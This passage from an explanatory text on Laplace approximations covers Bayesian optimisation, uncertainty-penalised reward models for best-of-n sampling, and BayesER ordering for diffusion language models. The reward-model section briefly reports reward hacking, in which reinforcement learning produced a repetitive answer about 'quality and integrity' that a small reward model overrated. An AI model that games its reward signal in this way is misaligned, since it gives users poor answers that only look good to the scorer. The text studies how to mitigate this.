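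In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) replaced that surrogate with a small ReLU network and linearised Laplace. They started each search with 20 random inputs and used expected improvement, the average amount by which a new input would beat the best one so far. Two of their three problems were standard test functions of two variables. The third was to find a 784-pixel image as close as possible to a hidden picture of a digit.

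Linearised Laplace did about as well as the Gaussian process, or better, on all three problems. On the image problem, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while linearised Laplace found a good image within a few steps. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, gave more consistent results than a plain network. Choosing λ once after each training run worked at least as well as adjusting it during training, and took less computation.

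Kristiadi and colleagues credit the success to the accuracy of the networks' predictions. If they are right, the uncertainty may have mattered less than the predicted mean. A search using the mean alone would have shown how much the uncertainty contributed.

The far-from-data behaviour, which helps in classification, does harm here. The prediction is now the network's output itself, with no softmax to turn a ratio of mean to standard deviation into a probability. Take the acquisition function

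α(x) = f(x, θ*) + β s(x)

where s(x) is the standard deviation and β sets how much the search values uncertainty. Far from the data, both terms change in proportion to δ. With a mean of 2δ, a standard deviation of 1.5δ and β = 1, α is 3.5δ, so the search always prefers the most distant input available. Even if the mean falls as −2δ, α still rises once β exceeds 1.33. With an unbounded search area the next input would be infinitely far away. The standard Gaussian process avoids this because its error bars level off at the width of the prior.

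Limiting the search area and spreading the first inputs randomly across it both reduce the problem. Kristiadi and colleagues also suggest using other activation functions, or an acquisition function that stays near the inputs already tried. Staying near those inputs reduces exploration but makes use of the network's better predictions there.

### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. It usually models the probability that people prefer the first answer as the sigmoid of the difference between the two scores. This makes it a two-class classifier, so Laplace-LoRA applies directly and gives each score an error bar.

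In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the system returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The larger n is, the more likely the winner is an answer that the reward model overrates. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example of overrating, in which reinforcement learning against a small reward model produced an answer that keeps repeating a few words about quality and integrity. The small model scored it 7.1, and a much larger one scored it −0.9.

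One proposal is to subtract a penalty from each score, equal to k times either its standard deviation or its variance. Suppose answer A has a score of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and answer B has a score of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. With k = 1, the standard deviation penalty gives A 2.5 and B 2.0, and the variance penalty gives A 2.75 and B 1.25, so A scores higher with either penalty.

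A 7-billion-weight reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the "gold" judge. It labelled pairs of answers, and a 70-million-weight model was trained on those labels. A 1.4-billion-weight language model generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. From these, Yang and colleagues calculated the average gold score of the selected answer for different values of n.

Without a penalty, the gold score started to fall once n was large, although the small model's own score kept rising. Penalising uncertainty raised the gold score considerably. Averaging several separately trained reward models also did much better than using a single one, and adding Laplace-LoRA to the ensemble improved it further. The paper's conclusion also mentions gains in reinforcement learning, but its results section covers only best-of-n sampling.

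The variance and standard deviation penalties performed similarly, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance at smaller n. One possible reason is that preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt. The Gaussian may therefore have a large variance in the overall level of a prompt's scores, which has no bearing on which answer is better. If this shared part adds a variance of 4 to both answers in the example, the variance penalty increases by the same amount for both, and A still wins. With the standard deviation penalty, the standard deviations become 2.06 for A and 2.5 for B, and the penalised scores become 0.94 and 1.0, so B wins. Penalising the uncertainty of the difference between two scores would avoid the problem.

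All of this evidence comes from one small reward model with an artificial judge, and a user without a judge would have no obvious way to choose k. Selecting from thousands of answers also favours those whose uncertainty the model underestimates. Ensembles have a related weakness, as Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which all the members overrated the same bad answers.

Later methods tend to build uncertainty into the reward model instead of adding it after training. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes 2025 work that represents data uncertainty with a model that outputs a distribution over scores, and model uncertainty with an ensemble. The 2026 paper itself treats the reward as an unknown variable and infers its distribution from a few example preferences in the prompt.

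### The order of words in diffusion language models

Most language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, predicts a token for every blank at once, fills in some of them, and repeats until none are left. Each filled-in token stays fixed and influences later predictions, so it works better to fill in the most confident predictions first. The usual rule fills every blank whose most likely token has a probability above a threshold.

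*Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) uses a Gaussian over LoRA weights to choose the order in which a diffusion language model fills in blanks. The method, BayesER, needs no fine-tuning. It attaches adapters with B = 0, which leave the released model unchanged, and estimates the KFAC curvature at that point from training data. At each step it draws several sets of adapter weights, runs the model with each and averages the token probabilities. The number of averaged confidences above a threshold determines how many blanks it fills, starting with those that have the lowest predictive entropy.

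BayesER uses the same Gaussian as Laplace-LoRA, but its predictions differ because it samples weights instead of linearising. With B = 0, changing A has no first-order effect on the output. The linearised network would therefore leave out A's uncertainty, while sampling includes it through the product of the changes in A and B.

Jiang and Park rank positions by predictive entropy instead of mutual information because a position can have low mutual information when it is still too early to fill it in. This can happen when the surrounding words are missing and all the draws give similarly uncertain predictions.

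They tested BayesER on Dream, a model with seven billion weights. The table compares the threshold rule, a rule that ranks blanks by the entropy of the model's own probabilities, and BayesER at the setting with the best accuracy. ECE, in percent, compares the geometric mean of an answer's token confidences with how often answers are correct:

| Task | Accuracy, threshold | Accuracy, own entropy | Accuracy, BayesER | ECE, threshold | ECE, own entropy | ECE, BayesER |
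|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (code) | 57.6% | 57.0% | 57.5% | 29.2 | 29.0 | 23.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 30.9 | 27.3 | 24.8 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 76.2% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
| MATH500 (maths) | 42.4% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 45.5 | 46.3 | 42.7 |
| Countdown (planning) | 18.9% | 23.9% | 32.1% | 66.5 | 60.1 | 29.0 |
| Sudoku (planning) | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.5% | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

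On GSM8K, ranking by the model's own entropy gave the full benefit without a Gaussian. On Countdown, BayesER clearly beat both simpler rules, although a method that tries out several continuations reached 41.5 percent accuracy with an ECE of 45.6. The HumanEval results used the curvature computed for MBPP, so a Gaussian computed for one task can be used on a related one.

The outcome again depends on the prior precision, since a wider Gaussian can lower ECE further but substantially reduces accuracy past a certain point. On HumanEval, the threshold rule took 13.4 minutes. BayesER with ten draws took 17 to 22 minutes when the Gaussian covered one layer and 29 to 53 minutes when it covered four. Covering more layers did not consistently improve the results.
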